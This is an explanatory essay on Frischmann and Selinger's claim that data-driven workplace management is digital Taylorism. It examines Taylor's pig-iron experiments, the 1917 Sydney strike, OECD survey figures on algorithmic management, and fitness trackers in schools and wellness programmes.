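# Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger on digital Taylorism and the engineering of workers

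## Taylor's scientific management and how the authors read it

Digital Taylorism is the use of sensors, software and continuous data to manage people the way the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915) managed factory workers with a stopwatch and a notebook. Taylor's system was called scientific management, or Taylorism. Its practitioners study a task in detail, set the best method and pace for it, and move decisions about both from the worker to the manager.

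Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, argue that Taylorism spread beyond the factory long ago. They made the case briefly in a Guardian article in September 2017 and at length in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018). The book is about techno-social engineering, their term for processes in which technologies and social forces align to affect how people think, perceive and act. Most of their cases come from outside paid work, including online contracts, social media, voice assistants and schools. Only a few pages are about work, but the rest of the book depends on them, because Frischmann and Selinger describe today's data-driven management of daily life as Taylor's system extended to nearly every setting. Much of their argument therefore depends on what that system was and what it did to the people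 under it.

### How the system worked

Taylor started from a conflict over information: managers did not know how long a job should take, and the workers, who did, had good reason not to tell them. At Midvale Steel in Philadelphia, which he joined in 1878, the machinists had agreed among themselves how fast each job should go, and by his estimate they held output to about a third of a good day's work. Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, called this "soldiering" and thought it rational. When friends in the shop asked him whether they should produce more, he told them that in their place he would refuse too, since under the piece-rate system they would work harder for the same money.

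His remedy was to collect that knowledge and give it to management. An investigator finds ten or fifteen men who are especially good at a job, preferably in different firms, and records the exact motions and tools each uses. He times every motion with a stopwatch and picks the quickest way to do each. He then removes the false, slow and useless movements and joins the rest into a single series, which becomes the standard until somebody finds a faster one.

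A planning department then writes out each worker's task at least a day ahead, with the method and the exact time allowed. Specialist foremen teach the method and check that the worker follows it. Anyone who does the task correctly within the time earns 30 to 100 percent above the ordinary wage. Taylor was open about the fact that workers give up their own judgment, and the first source of gain he lists is "the substitution of a science for the individual judgment of the workman".

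### Schmidt and the pig iron

His most famous illustration comes from Bethlehem Steel, which had some 80,000 tons of pig iron to load onto railway cars. Each "pig" weighed about 92 pounds, and a labourer carried it up a plank and dropped it in the car. The 75 men in the gang each loaded an average of 12.5 long tons a day, for $1.15. Taylor concluded that a first-class man could load 47 or 48 tons a day. He picked out a labourer he calls Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day if he obeyed, without "back talk", a supervisor who stood over him with a watch and told him when to lift, walk and sit down. Taylor writes that Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons by half past five and that he kept up that pace for three years.

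| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tons per man per day | 12.5 | 47.5 | 3.8 times as much |
| Day's wage | $1.15 | $1.85 | 61 percent more |
| Wage cost per ton | 9.2 cents | 3.9 cents | 58 percent less |

At the old rate per ton, Schmidt would have earned $4.37 for the day. The wage bill for the whole pile falls from about $7,360 to about $3,100, before counting the cost of the supervisor and the experiments. The work meant carrying 1,156 pigs of iron in a ten-hour day, or one every 31 seconds, and walking about eight miles with a load and about eight miles back.

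Taylor claimed that the rest breaks followed a law. Three series of experiments had shown no consistent relation between the energy a man spent and how tired he got. Still convinced that a law existed, Taylor gave the records to Carl Barth, a colleague who was better at mathematics. Barth decided that tiredness depended on the share of the day a man spent under load. He put the limit at 43 percent with a full pig of iron and 58 percent with half of one.

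Historians have discredited much of this story. Schmidt was a real man named Henry Noll. According to ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll (1871-1925)*, the standard he met came from a fourteen-minute trial in which a picked squad loaded one car as fast as it could on a cool morning. Taylor scaled their pace up to 75 tons a day, then took off 40 percent for rest and delays without explaining the figure, which left 45 tons. Noll loaded that amount for $1.70. An assistant wrote that most of the others broke down after two or three days, and Taylor himself admits that only one man in eight in the gang could do it. Wrege and Hodgetts, who reviewed the primary sources for *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (2000), call the anecdote erroneous.

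Taylor's description of the man is also inaccurate. He compares Schmidt's mind to an ox's, but Noll, the worker he called Schmidt, could read and write, served in the volunteer fire department and was building his own house. The corrected numbers hardly change the economics (45 tons for $1.70 is 3.8 cents a ton), but Taylor's claim that science had produced the target does not hold up.

### The argument of chapter 4

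Frischmann and Selinger approach Taylor through Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a critic of his field. From him they take the idea of problems that are "comprehensible in the language of computation", meaning problems that someone can state fully and solve by calculation. Justice is not one of them, because any formula for it depends on earlier human judgments about what matters and how much. Weizenbaum complained that people dazzled by computers treat every problem as computable. He added that if astrology is nonsense, computerised astrology is too, because computing power strengthens a technique without making it more valid.

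Weizenbaum also quotes a string of people from the oral historian Studs Terkel, among them a spot welder who says "I'm a machine". Frischmann and Selinger notice that everyone in the passage is talking about a job. Weizenbaum's account, they think, needs Taylor, whose techniques came before the computer and did not depend on it. Their argument, on pages 53 to 59, comes down to five steps:

1. Taylorism is an early data-driven technology. It joins a way of gathering data about workers to a way of using the data to direct them.
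2. It takes efficiency and productivity as the ends that matter most.
3. It assumes that managing labour is comprehensible in the language of computation, so that workers figure in it as inputs.
4. It works by rebuilding the worker's physical and social environment, and whoever controls the environment can control the people inside it.
5. The factory therefore produced, along with its shoes or cars, "machine-like humans".

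The assembly line is their main example of a rebuilt environment. Henry Ford refined it for mass production, though he did not invent it. Fordism combined the line with standard products, unskilled workers using special-purpose tools, and wages high enough for those workers to buy what they made. In an illustration Frischmann and Selinger borrow from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a medieval shoemaker could oversleep without holding up anyone else, but a worker who oversleeps in a modern shoe factory stalls every other machine, so everyone has to keep the same timetable.

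Frischmann and Selinger rely on Robert Kanigel, Taylor's biographer, for the effect on workers. Kanigel writes that Taylor and Ford both reduced the judgment and skill that the average job required, and that most jobs afterwards needed "less brains, less muscle, less independence". They also cite him on how far the system has spread. He thinks it "only modest overstatement" to say that everyone now lives a Taylorized life.

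### How well the steps hold

Taylorism can fairly be called data-driven, although the data were often thin. Frischmann and Selinger concede that Taylor's critics were often right: his prescriptions were somewhat ad hoc, and he relied on his own judgment where he lacked measurements. They add that cameras and computers later closed these gaps. By Weizenbaum's reasoning, that can be only half true. Sensors could have timed Noll to the second, but they can't determine how tired an employer may fairly leave a man at the end of the day. Taylor made that decision when he took off 40 percent, and then presented the result as a finding. This fudge supports Frischmann and Selinger's complaint about computation more strongly than their use of it suggests.

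Taylor very nearly assumed that all of it was calculable. He believed that even the motives of workmen follow laws, though with more exceptions than the laws of material things. He also warned that stopwatches and instruction cards lead to strikes and failure unless managers and workers change their whole attitude, which he thought took two to five years and could not be hurried. The line that Frischmann and Selinger quote to show his outlook, that in future "the system must be first", is weak evidence of it. The line comes from Taylor's introduction, where it concerns captains of industry. He is arguing that firms should train and organise ordinary leaders instead of waiting for great ones, and he adds at once that great men are still needed. His instructions to Schmidt, who "has to do exactly as he's told from morning till night", would have been better evidence.

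Taylor would have objected most to Frischmann and Selinger's claim that his system pursued efficiency for the ultimate benefit of managers, owners and capitalists. He opens his first chapter by declaring that management should aim at the greatest prosperity for employer and employee together. He concedes that it seems "grossly unjust" for a man who moves 3.6 times as much pig iron to get only 60 percent more pay. But he argues that consumers, a third party, ultimately pay both the wages and the profits, and in the long run receive most of the gain from any industrial improvement.

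That is a serious economic reply. But it does little for the seven men in eight who could not keep up, and the rest could count on higher pay only if employers left the targets alone once workers had learned to meet them. The historian Daniel Sidorick writes in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Scientific Management* that very few employers did so for long. Workers who passed the selection did earn more wherever a firm kept strictly to Taylor's rules, but Sidorick credits unions and strikes far more for raising Philadelphia's living standards. Frischmann and Selinger's account describes how employers practiced Taylorism more accurately than it describes the system Taylor designed.

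Frischmann and Selinger's claim that Taylorism "spread like wildfire" is too strong. They acknowledge that some companies and whole industries moved away from it, and that the assembly line now defines surprisingly little of manufacturing. Even in Taylor's home city, adoption was patchy. The locomotive builder Baldwin relied on its craftsmen and had no interest in the system. Cramp's shipyard and Bethlehem Steel tried it at length and gave it up as expensive and disruptive, though Cramp kept the reorganised tool room and Bethlehem kept the instruction cards, renamed "speed cards". Parts of Taylorism spread much more easily than the whole system. But Frischmann and Selinger are faithful to Taylor when they extend his logic beyond the workplace, since he proposed in 1911 to apply the same principles to homes, farms, churches, universities and government departments.

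The last step of the argument is the weakest, because Kanigel's sentence describes jobs, and a person with plenty of judgment can do a job that calls for little. Noll took orders at work about when to sit down, but he spent his mornings and evenings putting up the walls of his house. Taylor answered the charge that his methods made a man "a mere automaton" by arguing that surgeons also train under minute supervision with standard tools, and nobody thinks them wooden. The comparison is poor because a surgeon's supervision ends and he then uses his own ingenuity, while Taylor's workman could suggest an improvement for a cash premium but could not choose his own methods from day to day. Still, the failure of Taylor's defence does not prove the charge, and Frischmann and Selinger offer no evidence in chapter 4 that closely managed workers changed in any way that lasted beyond the shift. They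 propose a test for machine-like behaviour only later in the book.

### The Sydney strike of 1917

Many workers fought the system and so did not behave like simple machines. Frischmann and Selinger write in their Guardian article that workers in Australia went on strike in 1917 against time cards, decrying them as "robotism".

On 2 August 1917, 5,780 workers at the Randwick tram and Eveleigh railway workshops in Sydney refused to work with a new card system, according to the historian Lucy Taksa in *The 1917 General Strike*. The strike eventually involved nearly 100,000 workers across New South Wales and Victoria and lasted six weeks, according to the National Film and Sound Archive. Childe (1923), in *How Labour Governs*, explains that the cards were meant to show the exact time taken over each job, and that the men saw them as an instalment of "the notorious Taylor system". Childe has no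 doubt that there had been some deliberate slowing down at Randwick, which Taylor called soldiering. According to Museums of History NSW, workers could neither see nor correct what the cards recorded about them.

Wartime politics also played a large part in the strike. The Australian Society for the Study of Labour History's *The Great Strike in Goulburn* treats the cards as the trigger for the walkout and a poisonous political climate as the underlying cause. The strike collapsed, and the workers won nothing.

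"Robotism" was almost certainly not in use in 1917, because "robot" in the modern sense comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which dates from 1920. The *Australian Worker* of 9 August 1917 wrote of "Taylorism", in an extract that Honest History reproduces. The slip probably comes from ABC's *The Great Strike of 1917* (2017), which appeared two months before the Guardian article. That centenary piece attributes "Robotism" to the strikers and also uses the phrase "digital Taylorism".

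The example still holds despite the mistake, but the mistake makes the strikers sound as if they already shared Frischmann and Selinger's view of what such systems do to people. When union representatives gave evidence to a Royal Commission the following year, they said the workers had struck because they feared "the American speeding-up system", according to the Colonist's *New South Wales Railway Strike* (1918).

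## From the stopwatch to algorithmic management

The time cards at Randwick recorded how long each job took, but somebody in an office had to read them and decide what to do. Software can now both record the times and make the decisions. Frischmann and Selinger think this has made Taylor's system much more powerful without turning it into something else. Distinguishing between monitoring, algorithmic management and digital Taylorism, which often occur together, helps in judging that claim.

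### What the terms mean

Monitoring means collecting information about what workers do. A badge reader at a factory gate monitors workers, and so does a program that logs keystrokes, even if nobody reads the log. Algorithmic management begins when software does part of a manager's work, such as assigning jobs, timing them, or rating and disciplining the people who do them. Under digital Taylorism, management also sets the method and pace of each task.

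Software that schedules hospital shifts is algorithmic management but hardly Taylorism, because nurses still decide how to change a dressing. A handset that directs a warehouse worker to a particular shelf and counts down the seconds is both algorithmic management and Taylorism.

Researchers define algorithmic management differently, which affects their statistics. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as using software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. An OECD brief on the same survey also includes collecting worker data, even when no software processes it. By that definition, much ordinary monitoring counts as algorithmic management.

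The phrase "digital Taylorism" predates Frischmann and Selinger's use of it. Christian Parenti used it in *The Nation* in 2001 to describe high-tech workplace surveillance. In *The Global Auction* (2010), Phillip Brown, Hugh Lauder and David Ashton applied it to professional jobs, describing how firms turned skilled employees' knowledge into routines that could be built into software. *The Economist* published a column titled "Digital Taylorism" in 2015, two years before Frischmann and Selinger used the phrase in *The Guardian*. Also in 2015, Min Kyung Lee and three colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a study of Uber and Lyft drivers.

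### What digital tools add

In their Guardian article, Frischmann and Selinger describe three changes since Taylor's day. Employers can now collect data about workers cheaply and continuously, much of the monitoring is hidden, and software acts on the data immediately.

Taylor could afford to time only a few workers, but a company can now record its whole workforce all day for very little extra money. Frischmann and Selinger give the example of Amazon, which appraises workers continuously. An employer with a constant supply of data can revise the target whenever the figures improve.

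Frischmann and Selinger give a cashier's tablet and a phone that reports an employee's location to the employer as examples of hidden monitoring. Both look like ordinary work tools, whereas Henry Noll could see the man with the watch. But concealment is older than the computer, since the Randwick men could not see what the cards recorded about them. It is hard to measure how common hidden monitoring is today, because workers cannot report monitoring they do not know about. When the OECD asked managers about problems with the software at their firms, they reported failure to tell workers about it less often than unclear responsibility for wrong decisions, which 28 percent of those using such tools mentioned. However, managers are not a reliable source on their own firms' secrecy.

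The third change goes furthest beyond Taylor, whose planners worked a day ahead. The authors' example is the dispatch software at Uber and Deliveroo, which can assign a job based on where drivers or riders are at that moment, without a clerk to turn the measurement into an order. The speed doesn't make the order any more sensible, as with Weizenbaum's computerised astrology.

Frischmann and Selinger also ask what it would mean to Taylorize human labour completely. It would mean that society had accepted, perhaps without saying so, that managing people is a problem to be solved by calculation. It would also remove the boundary around the workplace, since people exert effort and attention everywhere. A phone that transmits its owner's location is an early example, because it can keep transmitting after the shift ends.

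### How common the tools are

The best international figures on employers come from the OECD, which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 percent said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average was 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40 percent. The kinds of tool differ as well:

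| Percent of managers whose firms have tools to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (schedules, tasks, clients) | about 90 | 69 | 25 |
| Monitor (hours, speed, location, calls) | about 90 | 67 | 32 |
| Evaluate (targets, rewards, sanctions) | about 90 | 35 | 11 |

The totals are high partly because the definition is wide, as the OECD points out. It covers 15 uses of software, and a firm that only tracks working time electronically counts as an adopter. Far fewer firms used the tools that come closest to a foreman's powers. Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23 percent to reward good performance.

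Even so, American firms stand out. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 percent of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had between three and five. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, adds in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), that 55 percent of US firms monitor workers' conversations.

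Workers report less of this than managers do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed the working-age population of all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025. According to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, 14 percent of workers in the survey said their employer monitored them with cameras, and 12 percent said it monitored their calls or emails. Algorithmic management was less common than digital monitoring. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that decisions made this way affect employees' working lives in a quarter of workplaces.

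These numbers are consistent with the OECD's, because managers report on a whole firm and workers only on their own jobs. A company that records calls in a single department counts as an adopter even if most of its staff never take a recorded call. Workers also can't report monitoring they haven't noticed.

The heaviest monitoring appears among people who work through online platforms. In *Algorithmic control*, a survey that the EU agency Eurofound ran with the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of participants reported constant time tracking. Two-thirds said the platforms monitored their communications, and half said the same of their screens. The participants sell professional services remotely, so the survey provides little evidence about employees in general. But *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a working paper from the Joint Research Centre, describes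 the same methods spreading into regular jobs across sectors and occupations.

How much monitoring and algorithmic management matter for workers seems to depend on how they are combined. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe*, found that some forms had no significant implications for working conditions, while jobs that combined every form had generally worse conditions. This is an association, and employers may install more of these systems where jobs were already bad. Still, the finding counts against treating every time-tracking program as if it imposed factory conditions.

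### Whether managers are disappearing

Frischmann and Selinger predict that Taylor's logic will extend to managers too (p. 59). If bad management wastes labour, then removing the waste "might entail getting rid of human managers altogether" and relying on smart technologies. They think this could happen soon.

In ordinary firms, algorithmic tools mostly haven't replaced managers. The OECD found that 60 percent of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and autonomy. Sixty percent also said their work now required more analytical skill, while 3 percent said it required less, and 32 percent reported a greater need for social skills such as empathy and resolving conflicts. The survey misses people who lost their management jobs, and managers may overrate their own decisions. Even so, the answers suggest that the tools have changed managers'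 jobs more than they have eliminated them.

A more modest version of the prediction has better support. In *Old Wine in New Bottles, or Novel Challenges?*, the labour historian Akgöz (2024) recalls that the sociologist Harold Wilensky predicted in 1960 that white-collar automation would strengthen top managers at the expense of middle managers, who had imposed Taylorism on workers and would now be subjected to it themselves. The 2015 Economist column made a similar point when it called managers in the digital world "mere widgets in the giant corporate computer". Akgöz believes Wilensky was broadly right but finds the Economist's version too simple, because studies of workplaces show software metrics mixed with human discretion.

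The Turkish metalworkers' union Birleşik Metal-İş (2026) goes further, arguing that the allocation of work, performance scores, warnings and dismissals now depend in most cases on an algorithm's output rather than on a supervisor. The OECD's figure of 14 percent for software that sanctions poor performance makes "most cases" doubtful as a general description, although Turkey was not among the six countries. The union also cautions that its research does not provide an objective inventory of the technology. Its account better fits platform work, where an app does much of what a dispatcher or supervisor used to do.

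Frischmann and Selinger do not predict a related change. A firm can keep all its managers and still have nobody on the premises who can explain a worker's target. Taylor knew how he had arrived at his targets, but in the OECD survey, 27 percent of managers using algorithmic tools reported that people could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

### "Simply a form of Taylorism"

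Frischmann and Selinger conclude that modern data-driven micro-management is "simply a form of Taylorism" extended beyond formal employment. Some workplaces fit this description very closely. Akgöz's article is a commentary on Moritz Altenried's *The Digital Factory* (2022). Altenried spent seven years studying workplaces in logistics, gaming, online piecework and social media for the book, which opens with the "ScanOps", subcontracted workers who scanned books at Google's headquarters. They worked to a strict quota, pressing a button on a machine that signalled when to turn the page, just as a supervisor had told Schmidt when to lift and when to walk.

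Other researchers also stress what has stayed the same. Woodcock (2021), in *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, complains of an "obsession" with the supposedly new role of data and algorithms in platform work. Cole, Radice and Umney (2020) pose "A new digital Taylorism?" as a question in the subtitle of *The political economy of datafication and work*, but they agree with Frischmann and Selinger more than they disagree. According to a review in Counterfire, they argue that employers are doing more to make workers behave like robots than to replace them with robots. Frischmann and Selinger attribute this to a way of thinking that treats efficiency as the highest end and every problem as computable, whereas Cole and colleagues attribute it to the interests of capital, which in their view shaped the technology from the start.

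Akgöz accepts much of the resemblance but objects that "digital Taylorism" is too abstract to cover such different workplaces. Taylorism also varied with local politics. Altenried found a works council, an elected body that represents employees, in the Berlin office of a Chinese-owned games company, though unions are almost unknown in that industry. The council existed because of rights German workers had won after 1918, so no one could have predicted it by studying the software. The methods also predate Taylor. Plantation owners standardised and subdivided the work of unfree labourers, and even timed it with stopwatches, long before European factories did.

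Akgöz was criticising Altenried, but the objection applies more strongly to Frischmann and Selinger. Altenried applied the term "Taylorism" only to work, while Frischmann and Selinger extend it to online contracts, where they describe an "emergent Taylorism" that nobody need have intended. Taylor's system had a planning department, a target and a wage. Once the term no longer requires any of these, it means little more than an environment that somebody has optimised for efficiency and that shapes the people in it.

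A further objection, from Klur and Nies, is that digital control also relies on workers' flexibility and subjectivity, meaning their initiative and their own sense of how to get the job done. Taylor wanted to eliminate both. Akgöz likewise distinguishes control that restricts workers from control that activates them. A client can track a freelancer's hours and watch the screen without anyone prescribing the best way to do the job. The sociologists David Stark and Ivana Pais add that platforms bring in a third party, the customer, whose ratings replace some of a foreman's supervision.

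Akgöz also doubts that the control is as complete as the phrase suggests. Citing Woodcock's research on Deliveroo, one of Frischmann and Selinger's examples, Akgöz warns that scholars may overrate these algorithms because they know little about how firms use them. Workers have turned the same tools against their employers, for instance by collecting and pooling their own data. Engineers once expected the technology to have the opposite effect. In 1974 the editor of *Mechanical Engineering* thought automation had sounded "the death knell for scientific management", because it would give workers more responsibility.

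Frischmann's explanation of why people obey smart technology fits consumers better than workers. In *Is technology re-engineering humanity?*, an Economist interview about the book, he says that people surrender to it "for the sake of convenience and cheap bliss". A courier who accepts the next job because the rent is due is making a different bargain, one that Taylor would have recognised.

The word "simply" therefore makes the claim too strong. The label is accurate for software that prescribes the method and pace of work, as it did for the ScanOps. A platform that controls access to the next job but lets workers choose their own method also measures work extensively, as Taylor did, but it doesn't use his central technique.

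### Remedies and the law

The remedies in the Guardian article are unions, regulation, a right to disconnect from work, and an end to the assumption that workers shirk. The last is harder than it sounds, because the Midvale machinists really were holding back, and Taylor himself thought it rational. To stop treating workers as shirkers, employers would have to remove the reasons for shirking, which means promising not to raise the target as soon as workers reach it.

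Desmarais reports that unions say they are struggling to negotiate over these systems. In the OECD survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms said their firm had consulted workers or their representatives. Consultation can mean anything from negotiating with workers to making an announcement, and the OECD wants more research on whether such measures work.

France has the best-known right to disconnect. Its law, in force since January 2017, requires firms with 50 or more employees to negotiate over how staff can exercise the right, and if the talks fail, the employer must draw up a charter. It does not ban after-hours email. Because a right to disconnect applies only outside working hours, it could help an employee whose phone reports a location at ten at night, but it does nothing about the pace of work during a shift.

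Some American states regulate the pace of warehouse work directly. California passed the first such law in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon had followed by 2024. The California law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. Workers who believe a quota has broken these rules can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. The law doesn't stop an employer from collecting the data or from setting a demanding quota that leaves room for breaks. Workers in other states depend on what the OECD calls a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules.

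The European Union has gone further, but only for platforms. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive would cover Uber and Deliveroo but not the cashier with the tablet. The EU's AI Act also leaves gaps, because many algorithmic management tools contain no AI. European policymakers are debating a wider law on algorithmic management. Proposals include a right to information and bans on collecting certain kinds of data.

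All of these laws leave the employer in charge of the system. Cole and colleagues want more. Monthly Review's *Towards postcapitalist tech* singles out the part of their essay that imagines data infrastructure under democratic control, though the reviewer finds it short on concrete detail. Frischmann and Selinger's remedies are more modest and easier to enact, but rules on quotas and dismissals address how employers treat workers and would not necessarily change the habits that Frischmann and Selinger fear such systems leave behind.

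## Fitness trackers and the acceptance of monitoring

Frischmann and Selinger worry that people who wear a tracker because one institution tells them to will object less when another asks for their data. One of their two detailed cases is about university students, and the other is about elementary school students. The cases are relevant to employees only through the idea of surveillance creep, which is the gradual spread of monitoring to new settings, data and uses, and people's growing acceptance of it.

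Engineers speak of "function creep" when a tool made for one purpose ends up serving another. The driving licence began as proof that its holder could drive. Later people used it to buy alcohol, and after the Real ID Act of 2005 the American government used it to keep suspected terrorists off planes. With surveillance creep, people also get used to being watched.

### Fitbits at Oral Roberts University

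In 2016 the press reported that Oral Roberts, a private Christian university, required students to buy a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps and measures heart rate, and to wear it for physical education. Students had to raise their heart rate for 150 minutes a week, and their tracked activity counted for as much as 20 percent of the grade. They took the class every semester, so they wore the band throughout college.

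Critics complained about privacy, but the complaint soon faded. The university had consent forms and clear policies, and it let students opt out. A representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, saw no privacy problem as long as the device did not collect location data. Students had previously recorded their exercise on paper, so the Fitbit seemed to collect the same information with less effort.

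Frischmann and Selinger think this overlooks how the paper journal helped students. A student who keeps a journal has to remember her exercise, decide what to record and put a number on it. After jogging for 21 minutes she can write 21, round down to 20, or claim 25 or 30, knowing that other people will judge her by the answer. Frischmann and Selinger value that decision even though she may be tempted to lie, because people constantly have to decide how to present numbers to each other. Someone who has waited half an hour for a friend, for example, may say "I just got here" out of kindness. A student wearing a Fitbit doesn't have to make that kind of judgment. The device records the minutes and sends them to the university, and outside companies may get them too. Frischmann and Selinger suggest using both tools, so that students would also write about what the data leave out.

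Frischmann and Selinger's evidence for the exercise journal is an analogy with note-taking, where some studies found that students who wrote by hand understood concepts better than those who typed. But a student who fills in a week's exercise from memory on Sunday night may not reflect on it much. Trackers also don't remove social judgment entirely. In *Steps, Choices and Moral Accounting*, Gorm and Shklovski found that colleagues in a national workplace step-counting campaign negotiated over what the steps meant, and that the campaign also affected people who had opted out.

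Karen Levy raises a different objection in Data & Society's *The Case for Precise Outrage*. Oral Roberts University had been tracking students' fitness and grading them on it, in one form or another, for fifty years. Levy's "hunch" is that the outrage was more about this policy than about the Fitbit. She accepts that digital monitoring might create a slippery slope, but she wants critics to identify exactly which feature of a technology bothers them.

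Levy's point weakens the idea that Fitbits make students accept monitoring, because a student who hands in a paper journal for a grade is also getting used to letting an authority measure her body. If the paper system already had that effect, the Fitbit added only continuous collection and the involvement of outside companies. A researcher could test this by checking whether students from the Fitbit years later accept more monitoring from employers and insurers than students from the paper years do.

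### The school watch

The second case comes from one of the authors, whose son came home from first grade delighted that the school had picked him to get a new watch. A letter then explained that the school district had a $1.5 million grant and was randomly choosing groups of pupils to wear activity watches for nine days, including in bed and in the shower. Each family would get a report on its own child, and the district would get baseline data on the group.

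The letter did not mention opting out. The father complained to the district's supervisor of health, its superintendent and its lawyer. By his account, nobody had thought of the watches as surveillance until he used the phrase "child surveillance program", and then people suddenly saw how creepy it was. Very little changed, because officials seemed to think better disclosure and informed consent would solve the problem.

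Nearly all the selected children took part. Enrolment was the default, the children felt special, and their friends were joining. Parents who refused had to disappoint their child and explain the decision to the school. Frischmann and Selinger accept that the watches may help to reduce obesity, and they do not want schools to ban them. They object to what they call a "hidden curriculum", which none of the adults who approved the programme had counted as a drawback. It teaches children that it is normal to wear a device that reports on them day and night.

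The story supports Frischmann and Selinger's view of how such programmes get approved better than their view of what the programmes do to children. A single word made other adults uneasy, which suggests they had accepted the watches because they weren't paying attention, not because their preferences had changed. The father does not report what the children thought about monitoring afterwards, and nine days is a short time to form a habit.

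### The slippery slope

Frischmann and Selinger's argument about creep has five premises:

1. An institution introduces a tracker for a purpose that most people approve of, and its immediate benefits seem to outweigh its costs.
2. Wearing the tracker makes people more willing to give data to authorities and outside companies.
3. They carry that willingness into other settings, such as insurance and employment.
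4. A more intrusive proposal then meets less resistance, and its supporters again consider it in isolation.
5. The steps add up to a level of monitoring that nobody ever weighed as a whole.

The behavioural economist Richard Thaler rejects arguments of this kind. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding anything. Critics often warn that mild nudges will lead to harsh ones. Thaler calls this "slope-mongering" and points out that anyone can make the same argument against anything, including free speech or the admission of women to the military. He wants people to judge each proposal on its merits.

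Frischmann and Selinger agree that many slippery-slope arguments are bad. Their example is the claim that banning assault rifles would lead to a ban on nearly all guns and then to the end of democracy, with no account of how one step would cause the next. They say a good slippery-slope argument includes a plausible mechanism and a reason it deserves attention. The mechanism they propose is habituation. They think apps for tracking friends would have been much harder to sell if drivers hadn't already got used to satellite navigation. They also imagine a school board that, after a few years of using activity watches, considers sensors that monitor pupils' brain activity to see who is paying attention.

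On Thaler's view, the board can reject the brain sensors when somebody proposes them. Frischmann and Selinger answer that years of living with the watches will have changed the board members, parents and pupils, so adopting the watches weakens the judgment people would need to decide about the sensors. This answer is good if the second and third premises are true, but describing a mechanism doesn't show that it operates. People may use friend-tracking apps simply because they find them handy. The driving licence acquired new uses because bars wanted proof of age and Congress passed a law, and neither required drivers to feel differently about surveillance.

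Frischmann and Selinger say their hypothesis about the Oral Roberts students "requires empirical testing". They add that college students may be able to tell when monitoring is appropriate and may resist it when it isn't, though they think this would be too much to expect of young children.

The closest thing to a test of the creep argument is *Sharing Steps in the Workplace*, in which Jensen and Shklovski observed a Danish workplace during a step-counting campaign. They found that employees who joined had different concerns from those who stayed out, and that privacy concerns changed over time. But the creep argument requires that wearing the tracker reduce people's concern, and that this reduction extend to other kinds of monitoring. Observing one workplace cannot establish that.

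### Wellness programmes at work

Employees mostly encounter fitness trackers through wellness programmes, which encourage them to exercise, lose weight or stop smoking. American employers pay part of their employees' health insurance, so vendors promise them that healthier staff will cost less. A survey cited in Miller's *Augmenting Workplace Wellness Programs with Biometric Monitoring* (2018) found that 21 percent of large employers collected data from employees through biometric monitoring in 2018, up from 14 percent a year earlier.

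Frischmann and Selinger take their account of corporate wellness programmes from the philosopher Gordon Hull and the law professor Frank Pasquale. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Corporate Wellness*, Hull and Pasquale (2018) argue that the programmes fail to pay for themselves and instead give employers more control over employees' bodies and home lives. Frischmann and Selinger ask why companies that care about profit would keep paying for something that doesn't work. They borrow Hull and Pasquale's answer that the programmes train employees to be submissive and to see their own illnesses as costs they impose on their employer. Hull and Pasquale blame this on neoliberalism, not on a plot by managers. By neoliberalism they mean a belief that markets provide public goods best and that individuals are responsible for their own risks.

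In a 2018 review for Jotwell, the law professor Mary Crossley points to one of Frischmann and Selinger's examples, in which some employers reward displays of happiness while deliberately making jobs less secure, although insecurity may make people ill.

Two large randomised trials have since tested whether wellness programmes work. Jones, Molitor and Reif ran one at the University of Illinois and reported it in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2020). The other took place at BJ's Wholesale Club, a warehouse chain with about 26,000 employees. J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States* describes that trial's first 18 months.

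| | University of Illinois | BJ's Wholesale Club |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | By person: 3,300 offered the programme, 1,534 not | By site: 20 offered the programme, up to 140 not |
| Programme | Health screening, questionnaire and classes, with paid time off | Eight modules on topics such as nutrition, exercise and stress |
| Rewards | $50 to $650 over two years | Up to about $250 |
| What improved | Screening rates | Share reporting regular exercise (up 8.3 points from 61.9 percent) and active weight management (up 13.6 points from 54.7 percent) |
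| No significant effect | Medical spending, productivity, other health behaviours, self-reported health | Clinical measures, medical spending, absenteeism, job performance |

The Illinois results held for up to 30 months. At BJ's, MedCity News (2021) reported that three years of the programme had made no significant difference to health outcomes, spending or retention. By then 25 sites had the programme and 135 did not. At the end of the study, more employees still said they had healthier habits, according to BenefitsPRO's *Wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021).

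The trials strongly support Hull and Pasquale's claim that wellness programmes do not deliver what vendors promise. They do not test the claim about training, because the researchers measured health, spending and work outcomes, not obedience or willingness to accept monitoring. The closest result came from Illinois, where employees with access to the programme were more likely to say that management made their health and safety a priority. That effect disappeared after the first year, and the programme did not change job satisfaction.

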